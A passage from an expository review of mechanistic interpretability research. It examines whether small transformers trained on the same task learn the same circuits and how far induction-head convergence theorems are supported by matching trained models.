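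The models' weights had almost no similarity, and their cores were nearly orthogonal, with an overlap of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But after the best linear alignment, two of the three correlations between any pair of cores were 0.999, and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how each core changes from one symbol to the next. The rules' eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, were almost the same in all three models and matched those of the chain's transition table.

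Schiffman reports similar results for six large language models. In each, a single direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and reversing the activations along this direction reverses the choice.

### Whether dissimilar weights mean more than different coordinates

The Markov-chain cores overlap about as little as random subspaces would. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of $3/64$, or about 0.047, and the observed values were slightly lower. Randomly rotating the residual stream of one trained model would give a copy with about the same overlap with the original and almost no similarity in its weights, but the copy would still run the same circuit, setting aside complications from layer normalization.

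Low weight similarity therefore doesn't show that two models have different circuits. But the high correlations are weaker evidence that they share a circuit than they look. In Schiffman's controls with twelve models, random three-dimensional subspaces had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65, and cores from untrained models had 0.90 and 0.79. Only the third correlation clearly separated the trained cores (0.95) from the random subspaces (0.16) and the untrained models (0.45).

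The task explains much of the agreement. The best prediction depends only on which of the four symbols is current, so a core that contains just this information consists of four points, which span three dimensions once their average is subtracted. A linear map can turn any four such points into any other four, so two cores of this kind correlate perfectly no matter how each model computed them. The chain's eigenvalues also follow from the task, since coding the symbols directly as ones and zeros gives them without any trained model. Random subspaces and untrained models failed to recover the eigenvalues, so training did concentrate the relevant information in a few directions, but this doesn't show that the models computed it in the same way.

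This chain is also much easier than the in-context Markov chain task. Its transition table never changes, so a model can store it in the weights and look up the current symbol without an induction circuit. That leaves little room for different algorithms. A harder test would apply the method to two-layer models that have to estimate a new table from each sequence. The comparison should still include intermediate layers, because in the three-layer model of Musat and colleagues, the final residual stream can contain the same copied answer whichever two layers hold the circuit.

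Linear comparisons can distinguish between different algorithms for the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-built six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm.

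The test measures whether a model's representations are closer, after a linear map, to those of its own variants than to those of another model. A score near one means the two models can't be distinguished this way, and a score near zero means they always can. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. All the models had at least 96 percent accuracy, so the test detected differences that accuracy didn't show. Graded scores are also useful because two algorithms can share some steps.

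In Schiffman's own results for modular addition, three two-layer models all learned to add by rotation but used different sets of frequencies. A change of coordinates can't explain this difference, because it leaves a rotation's eigenvalues unchanged, and those depend on the frequency. McCracken and colleagues turn one frequency into another by relabeling the numbers, but a single relabeling usually can't match several frequencies at once.

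These differences may fade with longer training. When Schiffman kept applying weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the models added frequencies until they approached the maximum of 26. Two models that use nearly every frequency use mostly the same ones, so whether two seeds seem to produce similar models can depend on when training stops. Without weight decay, the number of frequencies stayed small.

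### Which differences show up on new inputs

The cases fall into three broad groups, with modular addition on the border of the last one.

| Models | What differs | Group | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Markov chain | Directions that hold the core | Probably the same circuit in other coordinates | No difference expected |
| Three-layer induction | Layers that hold the circuit | Same circuit in other layers | No difference expected once training is complete |
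| Clock and pizza | Multiplying or averaging the inputs | Different operations within a similar overall plan | None left to test; scores differ |
| Bracket languages | Attention patterns and how well matched pairs cancel | Different algorithms, at least in part | Accuracy differs on long sequences |
| Permutation tracking | Whether the model computes parity separately | Different algorithms | Length limits differ |

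An exact change of coordinates can't affect the output on any input. Moving an induction circuit to other layers shouldn't change the output much either, if the match is equally strong, because the circuit still performs the same lookup. The move could matter for later training, though, because layer 3 is free to use the answer in another step only if the circuit is in layers 1 and 2.

Modular addition has only $p^2$ possible input pairs, and the clock and pizza models both answer the held-out ones correctly. An experimenter can tell the models apart only by looking at their scores or removing parts of the network. With only one circle kept, the pizza model fails when the inputs are certain distances apart, while the clock model's accuracy doesn't depend on the distance.

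Wen and colleagues tested models trained on brackets with sequences of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, and accuracy fell well short of perfect. Models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. The researchers then added a training penalty for predictions that changed when a balanced group of brackets was put in front of a sequence. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences, which is good evidence that the balance condition matters for generalization, even though many attention patterns can satisfy it.

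In permutation tracking, both kinds of model work almost perfectly up to about the training length and then fail quickly, but associative models generally stay accurate on longer sequences. An associative model starts to get the order of the objects and the parity of that order wrong at the same length, while a parity model starts to get the order wrong first and still gets the parity right on somewhat longer sequences. An experimenter can therefore often identify the mechanism from a model's mistakes alone.

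## Recovering a circuit without assuming which one it is

Researchers who look only for an induction circuit can find one in a model that is using a different strategy. In the handwritten-character model of Singh and colleagues, the memory strategy and the induction circuit copy the same label on ordinary sequences, so a head can have high induction strength whichever one the model uses. Swapping the labels distinguished the two, but the researchers had to suspect a second strategy before they could design that test.

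The alternative is to start from the trained weights and search for whatever parts matter. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a trained transformer into a program and then shorten it until a person can read it.

### From weights to a program

RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The version that Huang and colleagues use has four main operations:

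- "Select" scores pairs of positions, using a matrix.
- "Aggregate" turns the scores into attention weights and mixes the contents of the positions.
- An element-wise operation applies a function to each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.
- "Project" turns a variable into scores for the next token.

A program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. In the first layer, a head's score splits into the same four terms that Muşat and colleagues used for their tables. Each term becomes a line of the program, and the head's output becomes two new variables, one for the tokens it fetched and one for their positions. Later layers can use all of these variables, so every path through the attention heads gets its own variable.

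Layer normalization complicates this. Before each layer, most transformers divide the residual stream by its own standard deviation, which depends on everything in the stream at once, so the contributions of separate paths no longer simply add up. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a fixed scale:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;(x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta$$

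Here $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the stream's entries, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from the trained model, and $\gamma'$ is a new constant. They prove that if this replacement leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the program computes exactly the same function as the transformer.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. A one-layer model with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616 lines. The program can also contain arbitrary matrices and functions, so at this stage it explains very little.

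### Pruning and simplifying

The next step removes lines that don't affect the output. Every connection gets a gate, and training adjusts the gates to keep the pruned model's predictions close to the original's while using as few connections as possible. Where a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the signal, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. The researchers prune connections between whole components first, then paths, then individual query–key terms, so they never have to write out the millions of lines.

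They then try to replace each remaining matrix with a simple one, called a primitive, from a prepared library. One primitive matches equal tokens, and another matches each position to the one before it. If no primitive works, they push the matrix's entries towards small whole numbers and interpret it by eye. Primitives replaced 34 percent of the select operations in the published programs, which leaves much of the interpretation to a person inspecting matrices.

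The researchers treat feed-forward layers similarly, trying to split each one into functions of a single variable, which they refit to reproduce the model's outputs. This makes the program easier to read, but a refitted function could compute the right output differently from the original layer.

Tracing whole paths avoids a common mistake. Many researchers interpret a component by multiplying its output directly by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Huang and colleagues warn that this reading is illusory if the component mainly affects the model's output through a later head.

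Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. A match requires the same top prediction at every position scored in training, which is harder for long outputs. A program that agrees with the model on 99.9 percent of tokens, with independent errors, will match on only about 90 percent of 100-token lists. The threshold applies to the pruned program before the primitives are added, and at least two of the published programs fell below it afterward, to 80 and 86 percent.

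### Which models decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, counting and copying, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A model counted as generalizing if it got at least 90 percent of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right. The table covers the best-generalizing model for each task.

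| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 11 | 17 |
| Model generalizes to long inputs | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, decompiled | 8 | 9 |
| Model does not generalize | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, decompiled | 0 | 0 |

The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent letter in a string both shrank to the same three lines, which count the letters and output the most common one.

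The result most relevant to the convergence theorems is a model that copies a list with no repeated tokens. It has two layers with one head each, and its program is an induction circuit. The first select and aggregate act as the previous-token head, and the second pair acts as the induction head. The fetched token then gets a high score, and a constant bias gives the end marker the highest score when no other token has a high score.

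After writing 3 in its copy of the list 7 3 9, the model finds the 9 that followed 3 in the list and writes 9. A special rule for the separator between the list and its copy makes the model begin with the list's first token.

The search was not set up to look for this circuit, but the library contains the two matrices the circuit needs, which could have biased the result. However, the same diagonal and shifted diagonal are visible when the matrices are only rounded, without using any primitives, so the primitives only cleaned up a circuit that was already there.

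The method can also find circuits that a search for the textbook solution would miss. For nested brackets of a single type, with depth up to four, the program uses perfectly even attention to compute the proportions of opening and closing brackets. A feed-forward step then allows a closing bracket if there have been more opening than closing brackets so far. No head attends to the top of a stack, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' proof about even attention.

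On a harder copying task, in which single tokens can repeat but pairs can't, two models with the same architecture gave different programs. One combines three neighbouring tokens in its feed-forward layer and matches on the combination, while the other uses only attention. Both fetch the previous token in the first layer, so checking for a previous-token head would not distinguish them.

These counts don't show how often an ordinary training run gives a readable program, because the researchers tried many settings and kept the model that did best on long inputs. They also trained ten copies of the unique-token copying model from different seeds. Seven generalized, and seven could be decompiled, giving three distinct programs in total.

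### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues regard the method's failures on models that don't generalize to longer inputs as a finding about transformers. Earlier work suggested that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task, so a model that fails on long inputs probably doesn't contain such a program. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail when a short program exists, and there is good reason to think this happens fairly often.

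The researchers couldn't decompile five of the formal-language models that generalized, in each case because they couldn't replace the model's normalization with a fixed scale. One of the five handles brackets with depth up to three, and it was perfectly accurate at every length tested. Models for depths two, four and twelve all decompiled, so it would be very odd if depth three alone required an unreadable algorithm.

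An earlier checkpoint of the copying model supports the same conclusion. At step 1,400, the model copied 99.9 percent of short lists and 81 percent of the longest ones correctly, but the fixed scale didn't work, though it did in the final version. The earlier checkpoint probably already contained most of the induction circuit, and the normalization still mattered for some other reason.

To pass the test, the program must also reproduce the model's mistakes on long inputs, and a model that follows a simple rule within its training range can still make irregular mistakes outside it. To check this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, and required the program to match the model only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the six then passed the linearization and pruning test. For the other three, the fixed scale still reduced the match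 to nearly zero.

Some of the failures do seem to reflect a tangled computation. When the researchers kept the original normalization and only pruned connections, most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. This is better evidence of tangling than the failure of the fixed scale, although the test again includes behaviour on long inputs.

The link between generalizing and decompiling is also weaker across seeds than in the main results. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of ten models could be decompiled although none generalized. On the harder copying task, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

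A failed decompilation is weak evidence against an induction circuit. It means the procedure found no short program that matched well enough, which can happen because of the normalization, the range of inputs or the threshold.

### Searching along interpretable directions

Musat and colleagues search a much smaller space. They project a trained model onto the readable directions of their invariant subspace, then remove these directions one at a time. At each step, they choose the direction whose removal raises the loss least, or the first one they find whose removal barely raises it. They stop when removing any remaining direction would push the loss above a chosen limit.

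The test used the two five-layer models that learned chained lookups, here with two steps (two-hop induction). For example, the context might contain the pairs B C and A B, followed by A. The model has to find B from A, then C from B. All the symbols get new vectors during training, so the model can't memorize the pairs.

| Parts kept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trained model | 93.8% | 90.6% |
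| All 1,428 interpretable directions | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| Directions left after removal | 92.2% (7 directions) | 84.4% (5 directions) |
| Four "essential" directions | 59.4% | 71.9% |

The projection did not visibly reduce accuracy, so whatever these models had learned outside the subspace was unnecessary for the task. Small differences in the table mean little, though. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a test batch of 64 questions. If so, the apparent improvement from 93.8 to 95.3 percent is only one more correct answer.

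The surviving directions also imply that the second model retrieves C before the final A looks up B. The model first copies each token's predecessor into that token's position. Layer 2 then attends from the B in the pair A B to the earlier C that followed a B, and copies that C to the B's position. Layer 3 attends from the final A to this B and copies the C stored there. This order works because the training data always put the pair B C before the pair A B. The first model seems to prepare the answer in the same way, but its later layer uses position to find the B.

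#### Directions that aid the circuit

The four essential directions are the expected parts of this kind of circuit: a previous-token head, two matches and an output step. The others, called aiding directions, reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. In the second model, the only aiding direction makes a position in layer 2 attend less to copies of its own token.

According to the main text, the aiding directions raise accuracy marginally, but according to the appendix, their effect is much more than a slight refinement. The table supports the appendix, since removing three of them lowered the first model's accuracy by 33 percentage points. "Essential" here means that a direction belongs to the textbook circuit, not that it is more important than the others. A researcher who checked only for the four textbook parts would find them all but miss much of what makes the model accurate.

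Like ablating one head at a time, this search can hide redundancy. If two directions are interchangeable, it drops one and then has to keep the other. The directions it keeps are enough to do most of the task, but other sets might also be enough.

### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many explanations a single trained network can have, using networks small enough to check every candidate. They are feed-forward networks with no attention, trained on logic gates. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

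The first of two search directions starts by running every possible sub-network on its own and keeping those that compute XOR perfectly. It then looks for interpretations of each one, which label every neuron as a logic gate that fits its activations. In the main example, 85 sub-networks were perfect, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

In the second search, the researchers start from a logical formula and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they record a neuron's activation on one input and insert it while the network processes another. The candidate passes only if the output changes exactly as the formula predicts. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements in the network, including some for each formula.

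#### Why the counts are so high

Some of these explanations differ less than you might expect from the counts. A second XOR network had 114,230 interpretations across 59 perfect sub-networks. Two of those interpretations disagree only about the output gate, which takes its input from two neurons, P and Q.

| Inputs | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
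| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two gates would disagree only if P and Q were both 0, which never happens. In the same network, one formula combines "A or B" with "not both", and another rules out "both" and "neither". They fit the same two neurons and differ only in which activation counts as 1, so most people would call them the same explanation.

Other differences are real. Either of two neurons in that network can carry "A or B", much as several heads in a transformer can do the same matching. So even without the inflated counts, the tests don't identify a single location for a computation.

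The number of explanations also grows with network size. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement in the second. The researchers also found 3,209 valid sub-networks in the last layers of a larger model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

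XOR has only four possible inputs, so a network's behaviour on it rules out very few explanations. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of possible explanations, up to about four gates. Copying lists of up to 150 tokens is much more demanding, so a transformer that does this may well have fewer possible explanations. Repeated pruning by Huang and colleagues gives this some support. For 17 of 21 models, every successful run found the published set of connections, or a subset or superset of it. But all those runs used the same search method, which could keep finding the same solution even if many exist.

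#### How much uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. An explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control the model, even if it isn't the only one. If uniqueness matters, researchers could prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments that still left more than one explanation. They could also set a stricter test, requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit, or require it to pass several different kinds of test.

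They also consider the possibility that no test will ever settle the question, just as two formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions while describing different underlying quantities. They accept that large transformers may behave differently from toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why.

A small study suggests that separate groups of neurons in a pretrained language model can have the same effect on its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the Lion King's main character. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from the first step often changed the model's preferred answer from the final one ("Scar") to the intermediate one ("Simba"). Among questions where replacing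 all 12 did this, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it in 3 of 10 cases for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data. The study covers only groups of neurons at the last position of the prompt, so it doesn't show how many complete circuits these models contain.

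## How far a match supports a convergence theory

Suppose an experimenter has identified a trained model's circuit correctly, even though other explanations may fit the same network. The model has a previous-token head feeding an induction head, just as a convergence theorem predicts. It is tempting to conclude that the theorem explains why they are there, but that conclusion takes three steps:

1. The trained model contains the circuit.
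2. The training procedure in the theorem ends at the same circuit.
3. Ordinary training got there for the reason given in the proof.

Inspecting the model can establish the first step, and the proof establishes the second. Together they support the theorem's claim about the endpoint. The third step is a causal claim and needs separate evidence.

### From a shared endpoint to a shared cause

Bayes' rule shows how much a match is worth. Let $T$ be the theory and $R$ a rival explanation. After a match, the odds between them are

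$$\frac{P(T\mid\text{match})}{P(R\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid T)}{P(\text{match}\mid R)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}$$

One rival explanation is that a two-layer model with one head per layer has few other ways to solve the task, so any training method that lowers the loss far enough will end up near the induction circuit. If a match has a 95 percent chance under both the theory and this explanation, the likelihood ratio is one and the match doesn't favor either. Other rivals are more specific, since several proofs reach the same circuit but predict different orders of learning.

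An observation supports the theory more strongly if the rival doesn't predict it. One example is the temporary bias toward odd distances that Edelman and colleagues found. If, for illustration, that bias had a 90 percent chance of appearing under the theory and a 10 percent chance under the rival, seeing it would multiply the odds in the theory's favor by nine.

A match is also weaker evidence for the theory if the theorists took the reduced model's layout from trained weights, as Nichani and colleagues did, because the layout would have matched those weights whatever they looked like.

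A fall in the loss is even weaker evidence about how a model learned. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output was scaled by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three target neurons. When the output was scaled by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

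The size of the starting weights matters for the induction proofs because most of them assume weights that start at or near zero. Muşat and colleagues describe zero as a reasonable approximation to small random starting weights. An experimenter could check whether a normal initialization is small enough by scaling up the starting weights until the predicted learning path disappears.

### The case for simplified models

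Theorists can reasonably answer the complaint that their models are unrealistic by saying that simplification isolates a cause. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists use to build intuition about more complicated systems. Their main example is the deep linear network, a network with the nonlinear steps removed. For certain starting weights, theorists can solve its training exactly, and it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first.

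The same argument applies to the induction circuit. In the reduced model of Nichani and colleagues, only the statistics of the data distinguish the previous position from the others, and the head still learns to attend to it. Those statistics are therefore enough to produce a previous-token head, given a weak match in the second layer. This would be hard to establish by experiment on a full model, because everything changes at once in an ordinary training run.

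The theory also makes predictions about unrestricted models. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about training is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. In the earlier example with sticky and alternating sequences, the formula by Nichani and colleagues gives these initial changes at position 4, up to a common factor:

| Attends to | Score | Score minus average |
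|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 | −0.26 |
| One back | 0.64 | +0.38 |
| Two back | 0 | −0.26 |
| Three back | 0.41 | +0.15 |

The score for three positions back should therefore rise about 39 percent as fast as the score for one position back, whatever the learning rate. An experimenter can test this in an ordinary transformer by measuring the gradient on the attention scores, which avoids comparing weights in different coordinates. The measurement has to come early, after the second layer has begun to match symbols but while attention is still spread nearly evenly across positions.

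The theorem also covers more sequences than a test can. With ten symbols and 20 positions there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences. A test set contains almost none of them, while the theorem's loss is an average over all of them. This doesn't quite guarantee success on every sequence, though. The companion result on unusual transition tables holds with probability at least 0.99 over the sequences drawn from a table, so it may not hold for some of them.

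Of these arguments, the one about gradients best connects the theorem to ordinary training. Isolating a cause shows that it is sufficient in the reduced model, but a different cause could be responsible in a full one. The coverage also applies only to the theorem's model.

Simon and colleagues expect their kind of theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases because it aims to describe coarse averages over large networks. That reason can't excuse failures of theorems about the induction circuit, which cover only small handcrafted cases. *Position* (2026), an essay on how to do machine learning research, argues that theories typically hold only in limited circumstances, and that understanding a mechanism requires probing trained models directly. That standard is sensible, but it works only if theorists state those limits in advance. Otherwise they can dismiss any failed prediction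 as outside the theory's range.

### What frozen weights and single heads leave out

Musat and colleagues object that most earlier proofs analyze the training of one component while the others stay frozen, although competition between circuits is a basic part of language model training. They add that the few proofs that analyze several components training together cover only one or two attention heads.

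Chen and colleagues defend training in stages as a way to simplify the analysis. In their theorem, the feed-forward layer selects the relevant symbols exponentially fast, the heads sharpen at a polynomial rate, and the second layer's match eventually grows only logarithmically. Because these speeds differ so much, they expect the same stages to appear when all the weights train together.

The paper's joint run only partly supports the theorem's account of training. In the theorem, the correct combination of symbols, one and two positions back, gains on every other combination from the start. In the joint run, the combination of two and three positions back dominated early. The correct one overtook it later, and the loss then fell sharply. So the model reached roughly the right solution, but in a way the staged theorem doesn't describe.

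Joint training may not be the only reason the wrong combination led, because the run also violated the theorem's condition on the starting weights. With three heads and a window of three positions, the condition requires each head to start with at least 98.9 percent of its attention on its own position, even in the most favorable case. The heads started well below that in both the joint run and the staged run. Repeating the joint run with heads that start at 99 percent would help separate the two explanations. If the wrong combination still led, insufficient starting attention couldn't be the reason.

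The same condition illustrates the objection about heads. The theorem covers several heads, but it requires at least as many heads as positions in the window, and each position has its own head before training begins. Almost nothing about how the heads divide the work is therefore left to learn. Nichani and colleagues avoid the issue by using one head per layer in their proof, and leave multiple heads to future work.

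The theorems are correct about the procedures they describe, but these objections limit what a match can support. If a model with eight heads per layer learns an induction circuit, a one-head theorem may explain why the circuit is useful to learn, but not why three heads share the first step and eight share the second.

### Tests ranked by what they could refute

The tests below run from weakest to strongest. Comparing weights is the weakest test because a mismatch may only mean that the model uses different coordinates or spreads one job over several heads. A mismatch in roles is harder to explain away, but a match in roles is still evidence only about the result of training, not how training reached it.

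| Test | Result that would count against the theory | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | In comparable coordinates, the model depends on large entries outside the predicted blocks | Any other route to the same weights |
| Head roles | Removing all previous-token heads together leaves accuracy intact | Any other route to the same roles |
| Order of emergence | From a small start, previous-token attention forms before the match and the copying | Rival theories with the same order |
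| Scaling of emergence time | Under the theorem's conditions, doubling a long list roughly doubles the time instead of quadrupling it | Other causes of the same growth law |
| Response to changed data | A change that should redirect or slow learning has no such effect | Rivals that predict the same response |
| Intervention during training | The circuit forms on schedule although the experimenter has removed its supposed cause | Whether the same cause operates in other models |

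The entries for order and scaling use the predictions of Muşat and colleagues. If a theorem assumes that layers are trained one at a time, the order of learning can't support it, because the theorists chose that order.

#### Measuring emergence time

Scaling tests need a wide range of problem sizes. If the number of item–label pairs goes from 8 to 128, training time should increase 256-fold under a quadratic law and 16-fold under a linear one. If the number only doubles, the predicted increases are fourfold and twofold, and variation between runs could obscure the difference.

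The choice of threshold can also distort the result. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measures the length of the initial plateau as the time until a model reaches a set level of performance. In one of its tasks, the threshold had to stay close to the starting loss because learning speed after the plateau varied a lot between settings. For in-context recall, the threshold was 5 percent accuracy. That is too low for testing the list-length law, which needs a threshold well above $1/N$ for every list length $N$. With fewer than 20 pairs, a model that guesses one of the labels in the context already exceeds 5 percent.

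The optimizer matters even more, because the quadratic law comes from gradients that shrink as $1/N^2$ under plain gradient descent. Adam and AdamW largely divide out the size of the gradient, so a gradient a hundred times smaller needn't make learning a hundred times slower. If the law failed under AdamW, that would show that it doesn't carry over to common practice, but it wouldn't refute the theorem.

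Final performance doesn't reliably show when a circuit emerged, so that time has to be measured directly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found a non-monotonic relation between when induction heads emerge and the final validation loss, so earlier emergence doesn't reliably mean a better model.

#### Changing the data so that the theories disagree

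The best data tests are those where the gradient theory predicts something that a theory based only on the best final solution doesn't. The sticky and alternating sequences allow such a test. If 95 percent of the sequences are sticky, the formula gives the current position a score of 0.72 and the previous position 0.64. At position 4, attention to the current position should then start growing about twice as fast as attention to the previous one. The model still needs the previous token to count transitions, so the best final solution gives no reason to expect attention to favor the current position first.

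This data is designed to violate the theorem's condition on average transition probabilities, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular result. The gradient formula still applies while the match is weak. If an unrestricted model never showed the detour, that would seriously weaken the claim that this gradient drives ordinary training.

Musat and colleagues give a formula for how memorized pairs suppress the induction circuit's gradient. An experimenter could also test the theory by measuring this suppression at a single checkpoint for several data mixtures, without waiting for the circuit to form. If the suppression didn't follow the formula under the theorem's conditions, the theory would be wrong about how memorization competes with the circuit.

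Muşat and colleagues also suggest that repeated items speed up learning by shortening the effective context, and that special position encodings could do the same. This hypothesis is easy to test. If an encoding that favors nearby positions shortened the effective context but the model didn't learn the circuit any faster, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

#### Removing the supposed cause

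Clamping, as in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, shows which unfinished part delays the others. A more direct test of the gradient theory would interfere with the gradient itself. At every step, the experimenter would compute the predicted pattern of changes in the first layer's scores and subtract it from the actual update, leaving the rest of training alone. If the previous-token head still formed at the usual time, the predicted pattern couldn't be what normally produces it.

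The experimenter would have to subtract the predicted signal in every first-layer head, since spare heads could otherwise replace the affected ones. If the circuit still formed but later than usual, that would suggest that the predicted signal normally produces it and that training can also produce it more slowly without that signal. The experiment would also need a control that subtracts a random pattern of the same size, because any interference might slow training.

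### How little a few runs establish

Even a good test says little about how often something happens if it covers only a few runs. Suppose a share $p$ of all training runs are exceptions, meaning that they don't learn the predicted circuit. The chance that $n$ independent runs all match is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of exceptions:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

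| Matching runs, no exceptions | Upper bound on the rate of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Most runs could therefore be exceptions even if three seeds match. For several parents, Nichani and colleagues plotted three models, each with a different dependency pattern. If the patterns behave differently, each has only one run, and the upper bound on the share of exceptions is 95 percent.

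*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows that a small sample of networks can miss variation in the circuits they learn. Its 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, all learned to track the parity of a string of bits with perfect accuracy. To find each network's circuit, the experimenters replaced the activations of a group of units with those from a different input and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The smallest group that passed this test more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

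A random sample of three of these networks would have a 27 percent chance of showing the same circuit size in all three, and a 90 percent chance of missing the four-unit circuit. A sample of twelve would miss it 60 percent of the time. Since one network in 30 has a four-unit circuit, the 95 percent upper bound on how often this recipe produces one is about 15 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that they use the same training recipe, and that the experimenter reports all of them rather than only the best. Running a hundred seeds at one learning rate doesn't measure what happens at another.

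The experimenter also needs to decide beforehand what counts as an exception. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a circuit-finding method can return structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits when the inputs change. Counting each of these as an exception would understate how well the theory fits, while accepting any head that attends to the previous position as a match would overstate it.

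If rival theories also predict that training reaches the circuit, running more seeds won't show which theory is right. After 299 matching runs, an experimenter could be confident that at least 99 percent of runs reach the circuit, but still not know why they reach it.
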